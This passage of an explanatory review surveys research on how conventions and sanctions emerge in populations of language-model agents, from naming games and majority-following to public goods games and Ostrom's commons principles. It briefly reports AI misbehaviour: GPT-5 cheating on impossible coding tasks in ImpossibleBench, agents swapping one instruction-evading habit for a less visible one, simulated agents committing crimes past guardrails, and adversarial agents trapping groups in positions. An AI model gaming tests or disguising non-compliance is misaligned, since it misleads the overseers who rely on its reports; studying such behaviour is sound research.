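Ashery and colleagues found that populations of 200 agents agreed on a name in about as many rounds as populations of 24. To test how firmly an established convention held, they then filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name and added a committed minority, a few agents that always used a second name. Most of these populations had 24 agents, and those running Llama 3 70B had 48.

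Above a certain share of the population, the committed agents converted everyone else. This tipping point ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B, about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent. The tipping point also depended on which name the population already used, because populations of each model abandoned one name more easily than the other. With Llama 3.1 70B, populations abandoned the weaker name even without any committed agents.

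The payoffs cannot explain tipping points this low. If a share z of an agent's partners use the new name and the rest use the old one, keeping the old name earns on average 150(1 − 2z) more points per encounter than switching. An agent that maximised its average score would switch only when more than half its partners used the new name. The agents must have been reacting to their last few encounters instead.

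Punishment by such a minority would need to be severe. If 10 per cent of partners were committed to the new name and could fine anyone who used the old one, the fine would have to be 1,200 points to make switching worthwhile. At 25 per cent, 300 points would be enough. Group size doesn't change either figure, because agents meet one partner at a time, so only the share of punishers matters. In a public setting, where every committed agent could fine the same deviator, 10 per cent of 1,000 agents would be a far greater threat than 10 per cent of 20. Ashery and colleagues didn't systematically vary population size in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the share of committed agents or their number matters more to language models.

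### Larger populations leave less to chance

Flint and colleagues studied group size directly, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. Each population had to agree on one of two words, and the researchers tried eleven pairs. Because calling a language model for every move of 10,000 agents would be extremely expensive, they recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for all 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. They then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. Direct runs with language models closely matched the simulations.

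In every case, the winning word became more predictable as the population grew. Individual GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but the share of agreements on "African" rose steadily with group size.

| Agents | Agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Populations sometimes favoured a word that individual agents did not. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For two other word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree.

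The mechanism starts with small asymmetries in how a model reacts to its own history. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 agents chose almost equally between the letters Q and M at first. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. In a small population, a few chance matches at the start can fill most agents' memories with either letter before this bias towards M has much effect, but in a large population those chance matches largely cancel out and the bias decides the outcome.

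Flint and colleagues confirmed this with equations for an infinitely large population. For some pairs of words, universal use of the weaker word was unstable. For others, it would have been stable once established, but a large population starting with empty memories never reached it.

Anagnou and Salge point out that a convention fails their third test for a norm once repeated runs all reach the same outcome. They call such a pattern social scaffolding, meaning that the agents' interactions produce it but allow only one result. Boyd and Richerson argue that history decides which behaviour a group enforces, but history may have little influence in a large population of copies of one model. The model's biases might select a convention long before any agent is punished, though punishment could still protect that convention afterwards.

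According to *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), larger populations also suppress random drift in a naming game where agents have no points to gain or lose. In one run, 24 GPT-4o agents still moved towards a shared name.

### Whether the results come from training data

Barrie and Törnberg object that language models may have been trained on descriptions of games like this. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), they showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match was to repeat the same name. Fewer correctly predicted how the whole game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that Ashery and colleagues' program made agreement trivial by deleting an agent's other names after a match.

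Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli observe in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models thought they were playing against a single partner. Repeating a successful name forever makes sense with one partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The three also argue that agents reciting a known result would have ignored the committed minorities.

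The point about minorities is weaker than it looks, since a model that had learned to match its partners would also follow a stubborn one. Differences between models are better evidence. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although individual agents from all four models had nearly the same preferences. They would not have learned to do this from the published literature on coordination games. Flint and colleagues' simulations also address the objection about deleted names, because their agents reached agreement using only a record of recent encounters.

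Training data probably explains why agents repeat a name that worked, but it explains much less about which name wins or how the result changes with group size. The dispute over training data therefore casts little doubt on the size effects. It would matter more in a study of punishment, because the published experiments tell a model whom it is supposed to punish.

### Following a majority of up to 1,000

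In the majority-following game, agents need no memory and have nothing to gain. Each starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that for nearly all the models tested, the chance of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

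$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to align with one another. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random.

A group needs a majority force above 1 to agree even partially. To agree completely within a reasonable time, it needs a force above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size n, a threshold that rises slowly with n. In most of the models, the force fell as the group grew, and at some critical size it was no longer sufficient.

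| Model | Approximate critical size | Force needed at that size | Resulting chance of joining a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 | 1.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 2.2 | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 3.5 | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached agreement in runs with 50 agents. The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited, since the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size.

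AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* presents the critical size as an AI version of Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can maintain relationships. The comparison is loose because people have to find out what others think, while these agents receive a complete and accurate list. De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in simple counting as the lists grew, which suggests that the models could still read the longer lists but that the majority influenced them less.

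Newer models may not show this decline. In their 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size. A fixed limit on the size of AI groups therefore looks doubtful, and the critical sizes in the table may mainly apply to 2024 models.

The game gives a rough idea of how large a group can be and still maintain a common practice just by its members following each other. A larger group would need some other support, such as sanctions or a central authority. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes the set-up as having "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier. That is plausible when everyone gains from agreeing, but much less so in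 a public goods game, where the reward goes to the deviator.

### Populations trapped in a position they would not have chosen

The 2026 study replaced arbitrary opinions with 100 pairs of real ones, from energy policy to pizza versus pasta. Models have preferences about many of these, so De Marzo and colleagues added a bias, h, to the formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big) + 1\right]$$

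A bias of 0.2 towards one opinion exactly cancels a 60–40 majority for the other. Against a larger majority, the agent will more often than not abandon its own preference. If the majority force is strong enough and the bias weak enough, a population that starts with a large majority for the less preferred opinion will stay there. The theory predicts that this can happen when β is above 1 and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

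With a majority force of 2, a population can be trapped if its bias is below about 0.27. With a force of 3, the limit rises to 0.43.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started in favour of biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that position. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model ended up favouring renewable energy from any starting point. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a starting majority could trap Gemma groups, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Simulations with all nine models agreed well with the predicted boundary.

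De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for the trapped state, in which a group holds the opposite position to the one it would reach from an even split. The position need not be harmful, so a group that ends up preferring pasta could count as misaligned.

Stubborn agents can push a population into such a state. When the researchers added 35 of them to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group changed sides on the gender question and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The researchers warn that small numbers of adversaries can be enough. Fewer than 10 per cent were enough for some opinion pairs, but the 35 agents in the gender test made up about 41 per cent of the group.

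In the checks that varied group size, the bias tended to shrink as the group grew, so larger populations may be easier to trap. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that a longer list of opinions outweighs the model's own preference. Hu and Qu's experiment with unattributed assertions suggests that some of the effect may come from the repeated text and would occur even without peers.

This is compatible with Flint and colleagues' finding that large populations nearly always reach the same result, because the populations started differently. Flint and colleagues' agents began with empty memories, so a slight bias could decide the outcome. De Marzo and colleagues' agents began with a majority already in place, and in a large group chance alone is unlikely to overturn it. Even without punishment, such a majority can evidently outlast the agents that created it, though a few agents that punished dissent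 could make it last longer.

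## How available alternatives change compliance

In the examples so far, an agent could only comply or deviate. Most agents have other options, which can determine whether a given sanction works. In the compliance condition k × p × s ≥ b, b is the agent's gain from deviating rather than taking its best alternative, so a better alternative lowers b and makes deviation less attractive.

Suppose some agents share a server and have a norm of running large jobs only at night. An agent earns 10 points by running a job during the day and 4 by waiting, so b, its gain from breaking the norm, is 6. As in the earlier examples, each punishing peer takes away 1.5 points on average, so four peers are enough to make the agent wait.

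If the group adds a second server where a daytime job earns 8.5 points, the gain from breaking the rule falls to 1.5, and a single punishing peer is enough to deter violations. Using the second server is a permitted substitute, a behaviour that serves the same goal within the norm.

An agent might also split a large job into many small ones, which slow the server just as much but which its peers don't punish. If splitting earns 9 points, one punishing peer is again enough to stop large daytime jobs, because they earn only 1 point more. The norm appears to hold, but the server is as slow as before. To make the agent wait until night, four peers would have to punish splitting too, since it earns 5 points more than waiting.

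Finally, the agent might join another group, where a daytime job also earns 10 points and nobody punishes anyone. It still gains 6 points over waiting, but it now faces no penalty, however many punishing peers it leaves behind. Those peers can keep it only if it loses enough points by leaving. If it loses 6, leaving is no better than waiting, and four peers are again enough.

| Alternative to a large daytime job | Points it earns | Peers needed to stop the daytime job | What the agent then does |
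|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting until night | 4 | 4 | Waits |
| A permitted second server | 8.5 | 1 | Uses the second server |
| Splitting the job, which nobody punishes | 9 | 1 | Splits the job |
| A group without sanctions | 10 | No number is enough | Leaves |

### Permitted substitutes

The clearest evidence on permitted substitutes comes from psychology. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* found that rats sometimes punished for seeking or taking cocaine cut back more when they could also poke their noses into a hole for sugar. Sugar is not a close substitute for cocaine, so an alternative may increase compliance even if it serves a different goal.

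People also move away from a punished option when they have a safe one. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, participants earned points in a computer game with two responses. After a while, one response began to trigger a spaceship 20 per cent of the time. The spaceship's attack took a fifth of the player's points unless the player used a shield. Participants as a group came to prefer the other response, though this preference was not significant until the second of three blocks. Those who kept choosing the punished response had generally failed to learn that it caused the attacks, the same attribution problem that Wynn and colleagues' newcomers faced.

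In Köster and colleagues' berry world, the learning agents had permitted substitutes because harmless berries were plentiful. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested the opposite case by giving language models programming tasks with no legitimate solution. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks in one set, although the researchers had written the prompts to discourage cheating. Because the models had no honest way to pass, b was the full value of passing. The models had no peers and faced no sanctions, so the result shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be, but not how many punishing peers would overcome it.

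### Substitute offences

There is much less evidence on substitute offences. The closest case among language-model agents involves instructions, not peer sanctions. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), agents avoided engaging with one another individually by addressing the group as a whole. When instructed to treat members as individuals, they added members' names to remarks still aimed at everyone and wrote more internal monologue. The paper compares this to anxiety patients who give up one avoidance habit and adopt a less visible one.

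A group can also block an offence completely, which raises the same question about what agents will do instead. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town where agents running a Grok model could punch, intimidate, rob and commit arson. In some runs, software checked every action and refused the criminal ones. It refused 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crimes took place. But the software could not judge whether a permitted message was misleading, so a count of zero crimes doesn't rule out a shift from theft to deceit. (The researchers also designed the system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.)

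In a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the main offender did not change its behaviour when the software allowed crimes and punished them afterwards. This agent committed between 86 and 100 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The researchers acknowledge that the main offender's prompt had encouraged it to offend. If crime was part of its assigned role, no lawful activity may have been a good substitute.

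No published experiment appears to have had language-model agents punish each other for one behaviour but not for a similar one, and counted how often each occurred. Without counting the unpunished behaviour, researchers can't tell whether agents complied or just switched to the alternative. They would also need to run the experiment without punishment for comparison, because agents may use the alternative anyway.

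### How people choose between groups

Punishing members seems to put a group at serious risk if they can easily leave. The economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting people choose which group to join each round. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reproduces the study.

The experiment involved 84 people in sets of 12, who played 30 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they chose to play in a group with sanctions or one without. Each player started the round with 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6, as in the four-player example. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these on one another, and each token spent either added 1 to the recipient's earnings or subtracted 3. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 52 tokens when everyone contributed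 fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

At first, most people avoided the sanctions, and for good reason.

| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of players, first round** | 37% | 63% |
| **Average contribution, first round** | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| **Average earnings, first round** | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| **Average earnings of free-riders, first round** | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| **Share of players, last round** | 93% | 7% |
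| **Average contribution, last round** | 19.4 | 0 |

The group without sanctions then became a less profitable alternative. Its free-riders had relied on its contributors, and as contributions fell, earnings there dropped towards 40. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than these free-riders. Of the people who moved to the group with sanctions, 80 per cent raised their contribution, and 27 per cent went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

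This migration depended on a small minority of players. In the first round, only 13 per cent both contributed at least 15 tokens and punished others in the group that allowed sanctions. Of the newcomers to that group, 63 per cent punished someone as soon as they arrived, although they could have contributed and left the punishing to this minority. Punishment became rare as free-riding did, and by the end the earnings of high contributors who punished were less than 2 per cent below those of high contributors who didn't.

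Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the group with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the group without them. Players were not initially reluctant to join the group with sanctions, as they had been in the original experiment, and between 53 and 69 per cent chose it in the first round. But as in the original experiment, that group earned less at first in every laboratory.

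In further experiments, Gürerk tested punishment and reward separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high but declined to a low level. Telling players about earlier results made them more willing to join a group that punished, and reduced the losses from punishment in the early rounds.

### How language models choose

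In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with the same payoffs. They could not communicate, and the program changed their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table counts an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

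| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other models** | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
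| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. All the reasoning models also came from one company, and the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are each from a single run.

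As one would expect of agents with an easy exit, the o1-mini agents increasingly avoided the group with sanctions. One explained that it would contribute nothing because the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation. Agents whose cooperation collapsed in this way were also more likely to say they wanted to keep things simple, so some may have been avoiding the extra decisions rather than the fines.

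When the group without sanctions collapsed, people moved to the group with sanctions, but the o1-mini agents stayed even though they were earning only about 40 tokens a round. Moving alone would not have helped an agent, because it would have had no one to share a pot with. The human groups had a few early members who contributed and punished at their own expense, and the o1-mini groups may have lacked such members.

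The models that mostly chose the group with sanctions punished less, relative to how often they rewarded, than people did. Gürerk's players used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama 3.3 used about one for every 17 rewards and GPT-4o used almost none. These models may have joined for the rewards, or they may have contributed generously whichever group they were in. The main experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the same group offered both rewards and punishments. Repeating Gürerk's comparison between punishment alone and reward alone with these models would help.

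Heavy punishment could also eliminate the benefit of cooperation. With average contributions of 12.6 tokens, o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round before sanctions. It ended with 37, less than its agents would have earned if they had contributed nothing and punished nobody.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare Llama 3.3's average contribution with a human average of 18.3, which covers only people in the group with sanctions at the time. Including everyone else would lower the human average, so Llama probably contributed more than people did overall. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

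### Promises with a way out

A group might try to keep its members by having them commit to cooperate before they know whether they will want to leave. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models this in a population of 100 simulated players that tend to copy more successful ones. Two players first decide whether to make a mutual commitment, and each loses a small amount if both accept. They then cooperate, defect or leave. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either player leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1.

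The option to leave made players slightly more willing to commit, but once commitment had a cost, hardly any cooperated and many left. Suppose the exit payoff is 0.5 and a quarter of partners cooperate while the rest defect. Defecting then yields 0.5 on average, the same as leaving, and cooperating yields −0.5. With fewer cooperators, leaving is the best choice.

Song and Han then added a reward for keeping the commitment. A strict rule rewarded only players who cooperated, and a flexible rule rewarded anyone who did not defect, including those who left. With an exit payoff of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5, a player who cooperates with another cooperator gets 1.5 under both rules, before the cost of committing. Leaving gives 0.9 under the strict rule but 1.4 under the flexible one, with no risk of meeting a defector. Under the flexible rule, players learned to commit, leave and collect the reward.

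The strict rule produced more cooperation, but the flexible rule sometimes left the population better off, mainly when the reward was small and the exit payoff was high. Leaving was then almost as good as mutual cooperation and much better than mutual defection. An institution paid these rewards, but peers could create similar incentives by fining both members who defect and members who leave after committing.

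### Exclusion works only if life outside is worse

With exclusion, the group decides that the agent must leave, but the penalty depends on the same comparison. If a compliant member earns v<sub>in</sub> per round, an outsider earns v<sub>out</sub>, and T rounds remain, exclusion takes away

$$s = T\,(v_{\text{in}} - v_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose an agent with ten jobs left to run has an even chance of being excluded from the server group if it breaks the rule. Each job earns 4 points inside the group. If a job earns 3 points outside, an excluded agent loses 10 points, so the expected loss is 5. That is less than the 6 points the agent gains by breaking the rule, so it breaks the rule. If a job outside earns 2 points, the expected loss is 10 and the agent complies. If a job outside earns 4 points or more, the agent loses nothing by being excluded.

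A group can fine a member who is free to leave only up to the amount that member would lose by leaving. An agent that would lose 10 points by leaving has no reason to stay and accept a fine of 15. The group could collect larger fines only by making it harder to leave, or by taking a deposit from each member at the start.

Exclusion also requires a group willing to use it. Rehm (2026) studied this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, where groups of five language-model agents fished in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. Agents could write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round without its fish stock shrinking, enough for four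 agents but not five.

Before each vote, the agents saw a preview of the law's immediate effects. Bills whose preview listed an agent for removal made up 16.9 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of those bills passed. If votes to expel deviators passed that rarely, a deviator who would lose 20 points by being excluded would face an expected loss of only about 0.3 points.

However, Rehm's agents were mostly removing members to save food, not to punish them, and they may be more willing to expel an offender. One result is slight evidence for this. When voters read a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the bill provided, support for removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points. Rehm did not test a bill that met these conditions.

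What would happen to the removed agent had little effect on how its peers voted. Support for removing a peer hardly changed when voters were told that the peer would leave unharmed. It fell by 10 points on average when they were told that the peer would not survive, and by more than that in only three of the eight models. An agent's prospects outside the group may therefore determine how strongly the threat of exclusion affects it, but have little influence on whether its peers vote to exclude it.

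The timing of the removal mattered far more. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would remove an agent.

| What voters saw | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal, with the agent named | 8% |
| Later removal, with the agent named | 33% |
| Later removal, with no agent named | 55% |

Two thirds of the voters who saw the version with no name mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed it. This is encouraging for enforcement, because a penalty adopted in advance usually applies to whoever breaks the rule later. Agents may be more willing to adopt such a penalty than to impose one on a particular peer.

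Alternatives also affected how often agents tried to remove one another. When the group began with a shared reserve of 100 units, agents almost stopped proposing removals and instead passed laws to redistribute the reserve. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Letting the agents reason at length produced the same increase, but all the successful runs in that condition involved removing members.

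Some agents didn't try to exclude others even when they cheated. In another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which controlled the record of who had done what. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. The other agents kept filing complaints, but none proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

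### Choosing partners

Agents can also avoid a deviator without a vote, by choosing another partner. In theory, this could help offset what an agent loses by punishing defectors, since doing so may attract more partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this idea with groups of five reinforcement-learning agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. All agents could see each other's reputations, which rose when an agent cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents used these reputations to choose a partner for the next ten rounds.

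When punishers lost 3 points overall for punishing a defector, the agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed with or without partner choice. Partner choice thus did not solve second-order free-riding. When punishers gained 2 points instead, cooperation emerged in every version. Partner choice then increased cooperation and smoothed out repeated cycles of defection and punishment if agents could punish only their own partners, but it slightly slowed the spread of cooperation if bystanders could punish too.

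The rules limited how much a bad reputation could hurt an agent. An agent could not refuse a partner that chose it, so even a notorious defector could pick a cooperative partner and play ten rounds with it. Other agents could reduce the number of games the defector played by not choosing it, but they could not exclude it entirely.

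## Ostrom's principles for sanctioning, applied to AI agents

In nearly every experiment so far, the researchers decided how large the penalties would be. People who share a pasture or an irrigation canal have to decide this for themselves, and some communities have kept a working system going for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared such communities with others that had failed. One feature the successful communities shared was graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.

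### What long-lived commons share

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a forest, is hard to keep people away from and shrinks as they use it. Each user gains by taking more, while everyone shares the damage. In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users cannot solve this problem by themselves, and many officials concluded that governments had to step in.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reviews field studies that contradict this. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers who ran their own crude canals of mud, rock and timber grew more than farmers on modern concrete systems run by national agencies. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which ended the legal standing of local rules. The governments lacked the staff to monitor these resources, so in practice anyone could take what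 they liked.

The oldest system for managing a shared resource in Ostrom's 1990 book had lasted more than 1,000 years and the youngest more than 100. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In Valencia, farmers elect the members of a water court that meets every week and settles disputes on the spot. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the common forest's rules would let a minor offence go in return for cash and sake.

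Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She settled on eight broader design principles. The last column of the table lists what each could mean for AI agents.

| Principle | In a commons | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | No agent can join, or rejoin under a new name, unnoticed |
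| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits match what the resource can supply and what each user puts in | Limits suit the particular server or task |
| A say in the rules | Most of those affected can help to change them | Agents can propose rules and vote on them |
| Answerable monitors | Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Agents can check and replace whoever enforces the rules |
| Graduated sanctions | The first penalty is mild | A warning or small fine comes before removal |
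| Cheap conflict resolution | Disputes get a quick local hearing | Somebody checks an accusation before acting on it |
| Freedom to organise | The government respects the users' rules | Operators let the agents' rules stand |
| Nested layers | Small groups belong to larger ones | Small groups of agents belong to larger ones |

The principles of monitoring and sanctioning support each other. In some irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water, and the next in line waits at the gate, where they can see at once and with almost no effort if the current user takes too long. Levine and Modica's circle of members who each audit a neighbour works the same way. Nested layers extend this close monitoring to large populations, which is one answer to Olson's doubts about large groups.

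Michael Cox and colleagues later examined about 100 studies that had tested the principles, and two thirds supported them. Successful systems generally followed most of the principles, and failed ones did not. But this is a correlation across communities that differ in many other ways, so it cannot show which principles a group could do without.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk and punishment separately and together. Eight students repeatedly divided their tokens between an outside job, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put X tokens into the pool, it paid out a total, in cents, of

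$$F(X) = 23X - 0.25X^2$$

and each student received a share in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group earns most with 36 tokens in the pool. However, each student gains by adding more, and the only equilibrium is 8 tokens each, or 64 in all. Beyond 72 tokens, the pool pays less per token than the job does.

The researchers measured each group's yield, which is how much more the group earned from the pool than the same tokens would have earned in the job, as a percentage of the highest possible surplus. At the equilibrium, the yield is about 39 per cent. The table shows averages that Ostrom later gave for these experiments. In the last treatment, groups could choose their own fines.

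| What players could do | Tokens each | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only divide their tokens | 10 | 37% | – |
| Only divide their tokens | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39% | Gains wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 25 | 93% | About 90% |

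Fines alone raised the yield only to what self-interested players would be expected to earn at equilibrium, and the cost of fining cancelled that gain. Punishers paid 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents. Players used fines far more than theory predicts. Most fines went to heavy users of the pool, but a few looked like blind revenge on light users, which is a form of antisocial punishment.

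Talking worked much better, although nobody could enforce a promise. Players agreed on how much each would put in and mostly kept to it. With 10 tokens each, they broke the agreement in only 5 per cent of decisions, and with 25 tokens in 13 per cent. They saw only the group's total, so they could only scold a cheater without knowing who it was. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to stop the cheating, even though the culprit could have carried on unpunished.

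The 93 per cent in the last row covers only the four groups that designed their own fines, out of six that had the chance. The other two averaged 56 per cent and broke their plans ten times as often. Groups that can agree on fines may be more cooperative to begin with, so the figure is less informative than it looks. The comparison between fines alone and fines after one conversation is fairer because the researchers assigned those conditions. A later computerised experiment that Ostrom helped to run seems to have reached a similar result, judging by the headline *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

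Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a version of the game in Colombian villages that depend on local forests. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers imposed a limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty that only the offender heard about. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. This fits Ostrom's view that people need a say in the rules, but these villagers also couldn't talk to each other, and such infrequent inspection would weaken any rule.

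### Why the first penalty can be small

Ostrom found that first fines in the long-lived commons were often far smaller than what the offender stood to gain. Such mild fines would be a mistake if penalties worked only by making deviation unprofitable, because a fine of 1 point will not stop an agent that gains 6 by breaking a rule.

Her explanation is that most users comply conditionally, following a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others do, partly because nobody wants to be the only one holding back. Such a user has nothing to gain by deviating while the others comply, so no penalty is necessary, but the user does need evidence that the others are complying.

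Suppose ten people share a lake, and one takes too many fish. The second will stop complying if anyone else breaks the rule, the third if two others do, the fourth if three do, and so on. If nobody reacts to the first breach, all ten end up overfishing. A small fine prevents this if it persuades the first person to stop or convinces the second that the breach was an exception. The offender learns from the fine that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that the monitoring works.

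A small first penalty also protects people who break a rule by accident or in an emergency. For example, a careful agent that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of rounds would have a 64 per cent chance of expulsion within 20 rounds if the group expelled members at the first offence, but only an 8 per cent chance if it waited for the third. An agent that breaks the rule half the time still reaches its third offence after six rounds on average, so the group loses little by waiting.

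Small first penalties work only if larger ones follow for repeat offenses. A user who cares only about the payoff will keep offending until the penalty exceeds the gain, and in Ostrom's communities persistent offenders could face heavy fines or banishment. Graduated sanctions therefore inform most users and deter the few who care only about the payoff. Whether they suit AI agents depends on how many agents comply if others do, and on whether agents learn from seeing others penalized. The agents in *NormGym* did not learn this way, which would remove much of the benefit of a mild public fine.

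### A simulated fishery with votes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishing simulation on Ostrom's principles and presented it at a conference in 2026. If R is the number of fish left after a round of fishing, K the most that the lake can hold, and g the growth rate, the next round starts with

$$R_{\text{next}} = R + gR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right)$$

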